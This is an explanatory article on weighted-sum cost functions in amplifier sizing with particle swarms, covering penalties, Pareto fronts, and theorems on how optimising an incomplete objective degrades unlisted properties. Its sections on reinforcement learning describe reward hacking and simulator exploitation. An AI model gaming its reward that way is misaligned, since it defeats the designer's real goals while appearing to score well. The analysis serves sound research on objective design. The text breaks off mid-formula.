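# Unmeasured side effects of weighted-sum objectives in engineering optimisation and AI reward design

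## What weighted-sum objectives, particle swarms and simulators are

A weighted-sum objective is a formula that scores a design by multiplying each of several measured quantities by a chosen weight and adding the results. Engineers use such formulas to automate part of their work. A search program generates designs, a simulator predicts how each one would behave, and the formula converts each prediction into a single score, which the program uses to search for the best-scoring design. Because the search optimises only what the formula measures, a requirement that the designer has in mind but leaves out can get worse while the score improves. A similar problem arises when researchers write a score for an AI system to learn from.

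Amplifier design is a typical use. Once an engineer has decided how to connect the transistors in an on-chip amplifier, she still has to choose their widths and lengths and the currents through them, which is called sizing. Suppose she wants a gain of at least 60 decibels (a thousandfold increase in voltage), some gain left at 40 megahertz, a power draw under 100 microwatts and as little chip area as possible. She combines these four goals into a cost function, connects it to a circuit simulator and starts the search. Some minutes later the program returns sizes that meet all three limits and take up little area. But in use, the amplifier's output overshoots after each sudden change at the input and swings back and forth before it settles, which engineers call ringing. Her cost function did not include ringing, because amplifier designers tend to take clean settling for granted.

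### Objectives, constraints and lists

An *objective function* takes a candidate design x and returns one number. Where a lower number is better, engineers call it a cost function. The weighted-sum form is

J(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Each f is a measured quantity, such as the power draw or the gain shortfall in decibels, and each w is the *weight* the designer gives it. The weights act as exchange rates. If each microwatt of power adds 1 to the sum and each square micrometre of area adds 0.5, a change that saves a microwatt lowers the sum as long as it adds less than two square micrometres. Robohub's *Sample efficient evolutionary algorithm for analog circuit design* describes a circuit cost function in which each term is the normalised error of a specification that the design does not yet meet, and the designer sets the weights to decide which shortfalls matter more.

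A *constraint* is a condition that a design must meet to be accepted, however well it performs on other measures. Rashid, Raghunath and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Evaluation of Evolutionary Algorithms for Analog Integrated Circuit Design Optimisation*, compared a particle swarm with three other search methods on two operational amplifiers. They treated the circuit specifications as constraints and minimised only area. A circuit simulator tested each new candidate, and only those that met the specifications stayed in the population. Ghosh, Harjani and Sapatnekar (2026), in *NEMESIS2.0*, used both penalties and constraints. Their cost function adds a weighted penalty for each missed limit, and their program keeps only candidates that meet all the mandatory limits. Each penalty grows with the square of the shortfall and is zero once the design meets the limit.

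A *listed specification* is a requirement that the designer includes in the weighted sum or the constraints, so the search measures it. An *unlisted specification* is a requirement that the designer has but includes in neither, so its weight is effectively zero. A *side effect* is a change in an unlisted property caused by optimising the listed ones.

Some objectives include many more quantities than others. *Can an Actor-Critic Optimization Framework Improve Analog Design?* (2026) scores amplifiers on gain, bandwidth, power and phase margin, which measures in degrees how far a feedback amplifier is from oscillating. Ghosh and colleagues measure up to fifteen quantities, including how fast the output voltage can change, what range of input voltages the circuit accepts and how well it rejects disturbances on the supply line. They do not measure the random noise that transistors generate, though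 low noise may be the most important requirement for an amplifier that has to pick up a faint sensor signal.

A *simulator* is a program that predicts how a design would behave if it were built. For circuits, the standard family of simulators is SPICE, which takes a description of the components and their connections and computes voltages and currents from mathematical models of each device. SPICE is accurate but slow. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, full SPICE evaluation got through about one candidate every seven seconds, and a swarm run of 13,475 candidates took 115 minutes even when spread over several processor cores. They therefore had a language model derive performance equations for each circuit and kept the equations that agreed with SPICE to within 5% at three test settings. These equations are also a simulator, though a rougher one, and the same swarm run took 31 seconds with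 them.

### How a particle swarm searches

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in the 1990s, at first as a simulation of social behaviour such as the flocking of birds. The method treats each candidate design as a point, or particle, in a space with one dimension for each design variable. An amplifier with twenty adjustable sizes, for example, gives a space of twenty dimensions.

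1. Scatter the particles at random over the permitted range and give each one a starting velocity.
2. Simulate each particle's design and compute its cost.
3. Store the best position each particle has visited so far, p, and the best position that any particle in the group has visited, g.
4. Update the velocity v and then the position x of every particle:

   v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

   x ← x + v

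5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer improves or the simulation budget runs out.

MathWorks' *Tune Particle Swarm Optimization Process* describes the parts of the velocity rule as inertia, an attraction to the best location the particle has visited, and an attraction to the best location among its neighbours. In the simplest version, the neighbours are the whole swarm. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two attractions, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the program redraws at every step. The w in this rule is the inertia weight, not one of the weights in the cost function.

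One step for a single design variable shows the arithmetic. Let w = 0.7 and c₁ = c₂ = 1.5. The particle sits at x = 2 with velocity v = 1, its own best position is p = 3, the group's best is g = 5, and the random draws are r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6. Then

v = 0.7 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.4 × (3 − 2) + 1.5 × 0.6 × (5 − 2) = 0.7 + 0.6 + 2.7 = 4.0

x = 2 + 4.0 = 6.0

The particle has overshot the group's best position, and the program now simulates the design at 6. If that design has a lower objective value than the one at 3, then 6 becomes the particle's new p. If its value is also lower than that of the design at 5, then 6 becomes the new g and attracts every other particle from the next step on. A larger inertia weight makes particles overshoot further. The hybrid swarm in *Area Optimisation of Two Stage Miller Compensated Op-Amp in 65 nm* (2021) lowers the inertia weight linearly during the run, so particles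 range widely at first and settle later.

The procedure does not guarantee the best possible design. MathWorks ran its solver on a six-variable test function whose true minimum is 0. With default settings, the swarm stopped at about 3,106 after 12,960 evaluations. When the programmer bounded the search space, it reached 0.000006 but needed 71,160 evaluations.

The swarm receives only one number per design, its cost. The update rule uses positions and velocities, but not gain, power or phase margin. Cost affects the search only through the comparisons that decide p and g, which depend only on which of two costs is lower. The search therefore ranks two amplifiers with the same cost equally, even if only one of them rings.

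*Particle swarm optimization of a polarization beam splitter*, a worked example from the optical simulation software maker Flexcompute, shows how much information a single score can leave out. The device is a chip component that sends light of two polarisations to two different outputs, and a swarm of five particles adjusts ten widths along it. The simulator computes both transmissions at 31 wavelengths between 1,500 and 1,600 nanometres, but the score is the sum of the two at 1,550 nanometres, so the search doesn't use the values at the other thirty. Flexcompute points this out, and suggests scoring the entire range if the designer wants a device that works across it. The sum also leaves out how evenly the two polarisations are transmitted. The best design scored about 1.645 out of a possible 2, which is roughly the total for two transmissions of 0.82 each or for one of 0.99 and one of 0.65.

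In *RFChipAgent*, Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues (2026) met the same limit when designing a 60-gigahertz amplifier with two search methods other than a swarm. They observe that an optimiser working from a single score cannot tell a valid design that performs poorly from one that breaks basic circuit requirements. They therefore check every candidate's stability and the operating region of each transistor before the program computes a score.

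### Three faults that look alike from outside

An amplifier can score well but perform badly because the objective omits a property or gives one the wrong weight, or because the simulation is inaccurate. Any of these could explain the ringing amplifier, since ringing is commonly caused by low phase margin, which could have been omitted, underweighted or simulated incorrectly.

The engineer's cost function and constraints both omit phase margin, so a design with 40 degrees of it scores the same as an otherwise equal design with 65. Khodkumbhe and colleagues give an extreme example of a measure that omits something essential: a passive wire could achieve a deceptively high score on some common figures of merit for amplifiers. Requirements on the *operating range*, the span of temperatures and supply voltages in which the circuit must work, are easy to leave out because the property itself may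 well be on the list. For example, an engineer may list gain but simulate it only at room temperature, which leaves gain at other temperatures unchecked. Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) note at the start of their formulation in *PVTSizing 2.0* that a sizing that meets its specifications at one operating condition may fail at another.

Suppose instead that phase margin is on the list with too small a weight. The cost function adds 1 for each microwatt of power and 0.1 for each degree of phase margin below 60. A change that saves 5 microwatts but reduces the phase margin from 60 degrees to 40 then lowers the cost by 5 and raises it by 2, so the search accepts it. *CASCoDe* (2026), a system that sizes amplifiers and draws their layouts, guards against this kind of trade. Its score is the sum of seven performance ratios, each measured against a reference design, plus one point for adequate phase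 margin. A separate rule requires every ratio to be at least 0.8. A layout with six ratios at 1.2 and one at 0.3 would therefore fail, even though its total of 8.5 would be higher than the 6.6 of a layout with every ratio at 0.8.

The remaining possibility is that phase margin is on the list with a sensible weight, but the simulator miscalculates it. It might leave out some stray capacitance and report 65 degrees for a circuit that has 40. Ghosh and colleagues could count such errors because they checked the designs that passed their fast equations against full SPICE simulation. They sized seven circuits for 100 sets of specifications each. In SPICE, 583 of the 700 designs met their targets at the first attempt, and the other 117 missed a listed target because the equations gave different results from SPICE. One two-stage amplifier needed a bandwidth of 600 megahertz, but the design from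 the first search reached only 220 in SPICE. A good score that depends on such an error is an example of *simulator exploitation*, which has also occurred in stranger forms with simulated robots.

The three faults leave different traces. A designer who reads the simulator's values one by one, and not just their total, will find the wrong weight, because the output shows a phase margin of 40 degrees. The same output shows 65 degrees when the simulator is at fault, and only a more accurate simulator or a measurement on the finished circuit will correct it. For a missing property there may be no value to read at all. (A search that merely stopped too early is easier to spot, since its score is poor.)

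The repairs differ as well. Ghosh and colleagues fixed their failed designs by tightening the targets that the equations had to meet and searching again. For the two-stage amplifier, they raised the bandwidth target to 700 and then 720 megahertz, and the third design reached 638 in SPICE, above the 600 the original specification required. All 117 failed tasks succeeded within five attempts. Tightening targets or changing weights can only correct properties that the designer listed.

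### Reinforcement learning and reward functions

*Reinforcement learning* trains an AI system by trial and error. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the system to collect more reward in future. The *reward function* is the formula that computes the number. Like a cost function, it is an objective, because it gives each candidate a number and an automatic process looks for candidates with better numbers. The candidate here is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, rather than the swarm's set of transistor widths, and training raises a reward instead of lowering a cost as a circuit search does. Researchers call the objective being optimised a *proxy* when distinguishing it from what the designer wants overall, and they call behaviour that scores well but defeats the purpose *reward hacking*.

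Kong and colleagues already use reinforcement learning to size circuits. Their method is a common one called actor–critic, in which one neural network proposes sizes and another predicts how they will score. At each operating condition, a circuit that misses any specification scores the sum of its shortfalls, written as a negative number. A circuit that meets every specification scores 0.2, whether it barely passes or has ample margin.

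## Turning a specification sheet into a cost function

A specification sheet lists limits in different units, but a search needs a single number to compare designs. To turn the sheet into a cost function, the engineer has to choose a common scale, decide whether beating a target should improve the score, set the weights, and decide which limits every design must meet. Each of these choices can change which design the search selects.

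In *Automating the Sizing of Analog CMOS Circuits by Consideration of Structural Constraints*, Schwencker, Eckmueller and colleagues sized a 22-transistor operational amplifier to five targets, starting from a badly sized version. Bandwidth here means the frequency at which the gain falls to one, and slew rate is the fastest rate at which the output voltage can change.

| Quantity | Target | Starting design | Relative shortfall | Relative surplus |
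|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | at least 75 dB | 99.5 dB | 0 | 0.327 |
| Bandwidth | at least 54 MHz | 7.9 MHz | 0.854 | 0 |
| Phase margin | at least 70° | 34.0° | 0.514 | 0 |
| Slew rate | at least 42 V/µs | 4.4 V/µs | 0.895 | 0 |
| Power | at most 1.7 mW | 0.36 mW | 0 | 0.788 |

### A common scale

The starting design is 46.1 megahertz, 36 degrees and 37.6 volts per microsecond short of its targets. Adding these figures gives 119.7, which has no useful meaning. If the engineer recorded bandwidth in hertz, its term would be 46.1 million, and the search would in practice optimise only bandwidth.

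The usual remedy is to divide each miss by its target. For a quantity with a minimum T and a measured value y, the relative shortfall is

s = max(0, (T − y) / T)

and for a quantity with a maximum, such as power, y and T change places in the numerator. The "max" sets the term to zero once the design meets the target. With equal weights, the starting design costs

J = 0 + 0.854 + 0.514 + 0.895 + 0 = 2.26

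Dividing a miss by its target doesn't work when the target is zero or close to it, as with offset, the small constant error an amplifier adds to its input. Ghosh and colleagues instead divide each miss by a separate scale that they derive from the limits on that quantity. Besides minimums and maximums, their formula covers requirements to hit a value within a tolerance or stay inside a range.

Decibels are also easy to misuse because they are logarithmic. A gain of 75 dB multiplies a voltage by about 5,600, and 99.5 dB multiplies it by about 94,000. The starting design therefore beats its gain target by 33% in decibels and by nearly 1,600% as a plain ratio. The choice of scale makes no difference while the cost function ignores surplus gain, but it matters a great deal if the engineer decides to reward it.

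Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CAD*, leave their penalties in raw units and rely on the weights to balance them. In their system, language models that can read circuit diagrams propose transistor sizes, and a numerical optimiser refines them. Both work from the same formula, which Pan and colleagues call the Universal Cost Function:

J = P / P_max + Σ wᵢ × missᵢ + sanity penalty

P is the power draw and P_max its limit. Each miss is the amount by which a quantity violates its limit, or zero if it meets the limit. The sanity penalty adds 100 when the circuit doesn't work at all. The weights are 1.0 for gain, 0.1 for phase margin, 0.2 for bandwidth, 0.5 for distortion and 10 for offset.

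Pan and colleagues note that these weights express relative emphasis, not normalised margins. The same weight therefore means different things on different tasks. If bandwidth enters the cost function in megahertz, the unit in their tables, a design that reaches half of a 1 MHz target receives a penalty of 0.1, the same as for falling one degree short on phase margin, while one that reaches half of a 20 MHz target receives 2.0, the same as for falling 20 degrees short.

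### Shortfall and surplus

Suppose the engineer removes the "max" from the formula, so that beating a target lowers the cost. The starting amplifier's extra gain now subtracts 0.327 and its unused power subtracts 0.788, so its cost falls from 2.26 to about 1.15, although it is as slow and as close to oscillation as before. The search can lower the cost further without fixing either problem. Cutting the power from 0.36 to 0.10 milliwatts would reduce the cost as much as adding almost 11 degrees of phase margin.

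Ratios can make the effect much larger. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Design Circuits*, trained a reinforcement-learning system to size amplifiers. They scored each specification by the achieved value over the required one, or the required over the achieved where smaller is better, and added up the results. Applied to the five targets above, that sum gives the starting design

1.33 + 0.15 + 0.49 + 0.10 + 4.72 = 6.79

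A design that exactly meets all five targets would score 5. Power dominates because its ratio has no ceiling. Halving the draw to 0.18 milliwatts would add another 4.72, while raising the bandwidth to its target would add only 0.85. Wang and colleagues add constants that rank every design that meets all the mandatory limits above every design that doesn't. Among designs that miss a limit, though, a surplus on one mandatory item still offsets a shortfall on another.

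Schwencker and colleagues instead minimise the distance between the measured values and the targets, so exceeding a target also counts as an error. Their two finished amplifiers were within 1.5% of all five targets, with the gain down to about 75 dB and the power up to 1.71 milliwatts. This rule pushed the search to use the circuit's spare gain and power. However, it would also penalise a design that beat every target without making anything else worse.

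Counting only shortfall avoids both problems, but the cost function is then zero for every design that meets all the limits, so the search has no basis for improving those designs further. Engineers therefore usually add one or two quantities for the search to keep improving. In the Universal Cost Function that quantity is power, whose term has no "max" and so keeps decreasing as power drops below its limit.

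Pan and colleagues report two designs for one amplifier, both of which meet every target. Each design's cost is its power draw divided by the permitted 10 milliwatts, so the first, which draws 0.81 milliwatts, has a cost of 0.081, and the second, which draws 3.18, has a cost of 0.318. The second design has 5 dB more gain and about one thirtieth of the offset, but neither affects its cost.

### Weights and mandatory limits

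Equal weights on relative shortfalls still set trade-offs between targets. On the five-target amplifier, a shortfall of 0.54 megahertz in bandwidth counts the same as one of 0.7 degrees in phase margin or 0.42 volts per microsecond in slew rate. An engineer who worries mainly about ringing would not accept that trade-off.

Changing the scale and the weights together can reverse a ranking. Pan and colleagues report results for a two-stage amplifier that needs at least 54 dB of gain and 60 degrees of phase margin. They compare the full system with two reduced versions, one given only the raw diagram and one given no diagram. None of the three designs met the specification. The fourth column below shows the published cost, and the last shows the cost recomputed with relative shortfalls and equal weights, keeping the power term.

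| Version | Gain | Phase margin | Published cost | Cost with relative shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.2 dB | 48.7° | 2.41 | 0.66 |
| No diagram | 52.8 dB | 17.5° | 6.24 | 1.50 |
| Raw diagram only | 45.5 dB | 179.2° | 9.25 | 0.90 |

With the published weights, a gain shortfall of one decibel is penalised as much as a phase margin shortfall of ten degrees, so the amplifier with 17.5 degrees of phase margin ranks above the one with low gain. Using relative shortfalls reverses the order. Both rankings are arithmetically correct, and deciding which is better requires knowing what the amplifier is for.

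The shape of the penalty matters as well. The squared penalties that Ghosh and colleagues use concentrate the search on the largest misses. Squaring would reduce phase margin's share of the starting amplifier's cost from 23% to 15%, because bandwidth and slew rate are further off. It also makes small misses very cheap. Suppose that letting phase margin fall short by a relative amount v saves power worth kv in the cost, and that the penalty is ρv². The net change is

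ρv² − kv

which is lowest at v = k / (2ρ). That value is always above zero. With k = 1 and ρ = 10, the cheapest design falls 5% short, or 3.5 degrees on a target of 70. Raising ρ shrinks the miss but never removes it. A plain penalty wv behaves differently: the net change is (w − k)v, so any weight above k keeps the search at the limit. The engineer rarely knows k in advance, and it varies from one region of the design space to another.

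This is why some limits need a rule outside the sum, such as the one Ghosh and colleagues apply to mandatory limits. The Universal Cost Function has no such rule built in. A sizing run in VLM-CAD stops when the cost drops below 0.5 or the design meets every hard specification. A design that uses 8% of its permitted power and misses its phase margin by 4 degrees would cost 0.48, so the run could stop with the phase margin specification unmet. Pan and colleagues do count successes separately from cost. Over 60 runs on twelve tasks, 14 designs met every specification, and 55 passed a looser test that ignored power and allowed the design to miss one other specification.

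Wang and colleagues decide which items to make mandatory by separating requirements that a design only has to meet from quantities where more improvement is always welcome. In one of their amplifiers, gain and bandwidth were requirements, while power and transistor area were quantities to keep reducing. The trained system met the requirements with 2.50 milliwatts and 90 square micrometres, compared with 1.37 milliwatts and 211 square micrometres for a human expert's design. It scored higher because the saving in area outweighed the extra power, though a designer of battery-powered equipment might well have preferred the expert's version.

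### What no choice of weights can select

Assume now that the list is complete and the scales are sensible. A weighted sum can still miss the design the engineer would choose. Let each design have two costs, power and area, scaled so that 0 is the best value on offer and 1 the worst:

- A costs (0, 1): lowest power, largest area.
- B costs (1, 0): highest power, smallest area.
- C costs (0.6, 0.6): moderate on both.

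Neither A nor B is better than C on both power and area. If power has weight w and area has weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, then the weighted sum is 1 − w for A, w for B, and always 0.6 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower sum than C. An engineer could therefore try every pair of weights without finding C.

A design is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available design is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. These designs form the *Pareto front*, which includes A, B and C. On a graph of power against area, designs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum slides this line towards the origin until it touches the last available design. C lies beyond the line joining A and B, as seen from the origin, so the sliding line always reaches A or B last. If C had cost (0.4, 0.4), it would lie on the near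 side and equal weights would select it. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) argues geometrically that varying the weights reaches all parts of the Pareto front only when the front is convex, meaning that it bulges towards the origin and has no dents.

A weighted sum still finds useful designs. Cordone's *Decision Methods and Models* states the theorem that if every weight is above zero, the design with the lowest sum is Pareto-optimal. If another design were no worse on any cost and better on one, its sum would be lower, so the first design could not have had the lowest sum. This argument fails if a weight is zero. If area is the second cost and has zero weight, a design costing (0, 1) ties with one costing (0, 3), and the search may return either, even though the first is better.

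Other formulas can select C. Squaring the costs replaces the sliding line with a curve, and with equal weights the totals are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.72 for C. An engineer can also minimise the larger of the two costs, or minimise power among the designs whose area cost is at most 0.7. These methods help only with the listed costs, because the front has no axis for anything else.

### What published cost functions measure

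*Parasitic-Aware Design and Optimization of A Fully Integrated CMOS Wideband Amplifier* (Park, Choi and Allstot, 2003) used particle swarm optimisation to tune a simulated four-stage radio-frequency amplifier. They wanted a constant gain above 19 dB over more than 12 gigahertz, with the phase changing in proportion to frequency. The design worked with ideal coils. Replacing these with real on-chip coils, which lose energy and add stray capacitance, cut the average gain from 19.7 to 15.4 dB and left it flat only between 4 and 10 gigahertz.

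Park and colleagues used the swarm to retune the circuit around the real coils, simulating it in HSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE. They accepted any design with a cost of 100 or less. Over 40 runs, the swarm took an average of 429 iterations to find one, while simulated annealing, which alters one design at a time and sometimes keeps a worse version, took 10,418. The optimised amplifier had 19.8 dB of gain, flat from 0 to 12 GHz.

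The radio-frequency amplifier became less well matched, meaning that more of the signal was reflected at its input and output instead of passing through. The average reflection at the input rose from −21.2 to −11.1 dB, or from roughly 1% of the signal power to 8%. At the output it rose from −20.0 to −8.1 dB, or from 1% to about 15%. Designers often ask for −10 dB or lower. Park and colleagues describe both ports as matched. They do not publish the terms or weights of their cost function, which may have left out matching or given it too little weight relative to gain. They also give no figures for noise, distortion, power draw or behaviour at different temperatures.

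The two functions from 2026 are documented well enough to compare item by item. For the 2003 amplifier, the table shows which properties appear in the published results.

| Property | Park and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bandwidth | yes | yes | yes |
| Phase margin | no | yes | yes |
| Power | no | yes | yes |
| Slew rate | no | no | yes |
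| Input and output voltage ranges | no | no | yes |
| Rejection of supply and common-mode disturbances | no | no | yes |
| Chip area | no | no | yes |
| Distortion | no | yes | no |
| Offset | no | yes | no |
| Input and output matching | yes | no | no |
| Noise | no | no | no |
| Range of temperatures | no | no | no |

(A common-mode disturbance is one that reaches both inputs of an amplifier equally.) Ghosh and colleagues have the longest list, with more than twice as many quantities as Pan and colleagues, but it leaves out distortion and offset, which Pan and colleagues include. Some omissions are reasonable for a given use, since slew rate matters little for a small radio signal and matching matters little inside a low-frequency chip. Omitting noise is harder to excuse, and noise can be listed. One of the amplifiers that Wang and colleagues sized came from a student design contest whose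 rules set a noise limit. Random search and a competing optimiser both missed that limit by under 3%, and the miss was obvious because noise was on the list.

Ghosh and colleagues also compare their swarm with two other population-based searches, using the same cost function, starting population and number of candidates. On a high-gain version of the two-stage amplifier, the swarm's design drew 67 microwatts and occupied 276 square micrometres. Differential evolution, which builds new candidates from scaled differences between existing ones, gave a design that drew 44 microwatts and occupied 175 square micrometres, though the swarm's design had the highest unity-gain frequency of the three. The final design therefore depends partly on the search method as well as on the cost function.

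Tightening a target adds a step to writing the function, because the T in the formula no longer has to equal the figure on the specification sheet. The two-stage amplifier that missed its bandwidth in SPICE also missed its limits for unity-gain frequency, the lower end of its input range and slew rate in both directions. For the slew rate on falling signals, T rose from the required 900 volts per microsecond to 1,000, and the third design reached 904.5.

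The repairs worsened other properties of the circuit. Between the first design and the third, the gain fell from 34.1 to 29.7 dB, still above the required 25, and the area grew from 37 to 48.5 square micrometres. Both changes appear in the published results because Ghosh and colleagues measured gain and area. Noise, distortion and offset may have changed too, but the program did not compute them.

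## Why the search gives up properties that carry no weight

A search can lose an unlisted property in two ways. In *indifference*, many designs get the same score, so it is left to chance whether the search picks one that has the property. In *pressure*, the property uses a resource that the listed quantities also need, such as power or chip area, so the search improves its score by taking that resource away. The property keeps getting worse for as long as this raises the score.

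### Indifference

A cost function that counts only shortfalls is zero for every design that meets all the limits, and usually many designs do. The amplifier that Schwencker and colleagues sized has 22 transistors, so it has 44 widths and lengths. If a search can set all 44 and has to hit five targets exactly, each target typically removes one degree of freedom, which leaves a 39-dimensional family of designs with the same score. The family is even larger if designs may exceed the targets.

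Chance largely determines which of these designs the search returns. In a particle swarm, the first design to reach an objective value of zero stays the group's best, because no later design can have a lower value. The search returns it with whatever unlisted properties it happens to have. A second run with different random numbers would probably return another design, with different values for those properties.

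An engineer who sizes the amplifier by hand follows many rules that she would never put on a specification sheet. Schwencker and colleagues observe that designers usually specify only what is critical for the application, and that automatic sizing from such a list often produces circuits that break basic design rules. Their example is the current mirror, a pair of transistors that copies a current from one branch of a circuit to another. Both transistors need a minimum area, because small transistors are more sensitive to mismatch, the slight manufacturing differences between parts meant to be identical. Both also have to operate in saturation, the region where a transistor acts as a current source controlled by its gate voltage. The whole amplifier has 165 inequality rules of this kind.

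With so many rules, a small chance of breaking each one adds up. Suppose that an amplifier has 154 unlisted rules, that each holds in 99% of the designs that meet the listed specifications, and that the rules are independent of each other. The share of designs in which all of them hold is

0.99¹⁵⁴ ≈ 0.21

so about four out of five acceptable-looking designs break at least one rule. The result is very sensitive to the 99%. If each rule held in 99.9% of designs, 86% would satisfy them all, and if each held in 95%, only about one design in 2,700 would.

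The assumption that rules fail independently is illustrative, and real circuits don't satisfy it. Two rules about the same transistor depend on the same width, length and current, so they tend to hold or fail together. If all 154 rules failed in exactly the same designs, 99% of designs would have no faults, whereas if the failures were spread as widely as possible, every design would break at least one rule. The average number of broken rules per design is 1.54 in every case, because averages add whether or not the rules are independent. The calculation also treats the search as a random draw from the acceptable designs. A search that makes small changes to an expert's design would probably break fewer rules.

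### Pressure

Suppose that an engineer has 12 units of supply current to share between three parts of a circuit. The first part improves bandwidth, the second improves slew rate and the third reduces noise. If the parts receive a, b and c units, the design's true value to her is

V = √a + √b + √c, with a + b + c ≤ 12

The square roots mean that each extra unit of current helps less than the one before. She forgets to list noise, so the search maximises only √a + √b. The table shows the search moving current from the third part to the other two.

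| a, b, c | Objective √a + √b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The objective rises at every step. The true value rises at first, because the two listed parts were short of current, but then falls. The search works the same way throughout, yet it begins to harm the engineer after initially helping her, and she cannot detect the change from the score.

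The turning point comes where one more unit of current has the same value in the first part, 1/(2√a), as in the third, 1/(2√c). At (3, 3, 6) these values are 0.29 and 0.20, so moving current away from the third part raises the true value. At (4, 4, 4) they are equal. At (5, 5, 2) they are 0.22 and 0.35, so each further transfer lowers the true value. The final step adds 0.43 to the objective but takes 0.99 from the true value, because the last units of current removed from the third part are the most valuable.

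Other starting points give different curves. A search that starts at (4, 4, 4) reduces the true value from its first step. One that starts at (1, 1, 1) has nine unused units, so it can raise a and b to 5.5 each without touching c, which takes the true value from 3.00 to 5.69. After that, it can raise the score further only by taking the last unit from c, and the final design is still worth more than the starting one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on scores for AI systems, notes that an imperfect objective doesn't always make the true value rise and then fall. It lists other patterns from an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

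Listed properties can also lose ground once they pass their limits. The Universal Cost Function of Pan and colleagues still rewards lower power at that point, so the search favours designs that give up any surplus that uses power. Gain beyond its limit has zero weight, just as noise does when the engineer leaves it out of the function.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In the current-sharing example, complete optimisation leaves nothing for the unlisted part. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that this happens in a broad class of problems and shows when the loss has no limit. The paper describes a human giving a robot an incomplete objective, but the results apply to any optimiser that meets the assumptions.

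Their model describes the world as a list of L *attributes*, each a number that the human would like to be higher. Noise, for instance, would enter as quietness. The assumptions are:

- The human's utility, U, is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A continuous constraint, C ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so lowering one always makes room to raise another.
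- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot's objective is continuous, rises with each listed attribute and ignores at least one of the L attributes.
- The robot optimises completely, meaning that its objective reaches the highest possible value or gets as close to it as anyone cares to ask.

The first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum. If an unlisted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and raise a listed one in exchange. That would improve the objective, so the state could not have been final.

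Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a final state may not be bad. The human loses little if the attribute has a high floor or barely matters to them. In the current-sharing example, the floor is zero and the final design still has a true value of 4.90.

Their main theorem adds the condition that, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any u and any incomplete objective, complete optimisation leaves the human with a utility of u or less, provided that the minimum value of an unlisted attribute is low enough.

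1. Take all possible states with a utility of at least u. Because the set is compact, one of them has the highest objective. Call it s.
2. Starting from s, lower an unlisted attribute a little and use the room to raise a listed one. The constraint allows this exchange, and the floor allows it too if it is low enough.
3. The new state has a higher objective than s. Since s had the highest objective of all states with a utility of at least u, the new state must have a utility below u.
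4. Complete optimisation eventually takes the objective above its value at s and keeps it there if the objective converges. Every state it then visits has a utility below u.

(If no possible state has a utility of u, the result is immediate.) The converse also holds, because when the condition fails for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete objective that a robot can push to its maximum while utility keeps returning to at least u. The condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient to guarantee harm from every incomplete objective.

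Two small changes to the current-sharing example show what the compactness condition and the floor each do. First, let the true value be a + b + c, with the same budget of 12 and no square roots. Moving one unit from c to a never changes the total, however many times the search repeats it. The set of states worth exactly 12 isn't compact, because a can grow without limit as c falls. Optimising a + b keeps lowering c but leaves the engineer no worse off than any other full use of the budget.

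Now let a, b and c measure how far three properties are above or below a reference level, so they can be negative, and let the true value be −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ − e⁻ᶜ. Each further unit of shortfall now lowers the true value by more than the last, and the set is compact. At (4, 4, 4) the objective, −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, is −0.037 and the true value is −0.055. The result of optimising the objective completely depends on the lower limit on c.

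| Floor for c | Final a, b, c | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 6, 0 | −0.005 | −1.0 |
| −4 | 8, 8, −4 | −0.0007 | −54.6 |
| −10 | 11, 11, −10 | −0.00003 | −22,026 |

The search gains almost nothing from the later exchanges and still makes them, because any improvement in the objective counts.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility that a small increase adds, divided by the amount of the constraint it uses up. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if utility and constraint are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and if raising an attribute always uses up some minimum amount of the constraint. The exponential example satisfies all three conditions.

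Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. A system that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) has a utility of 16. If it improves the first two attributes equally, it passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20. If no attribute can be negative, it ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations, utility rose and then fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes they put in the objective.

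A later theorem gives a similar warning without any shared budget. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model something closer to indifference. In their simplest case, each possible outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the others, and the objective contains a limited amount of information about which are safe. A capable optimiser picks the highest-scoring outcome it can bring about. If the objective contains little information, that choice is hardly better than an outcome drawn at random, and most outcomes are unsafe. The information that the objective needs is at least

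(1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

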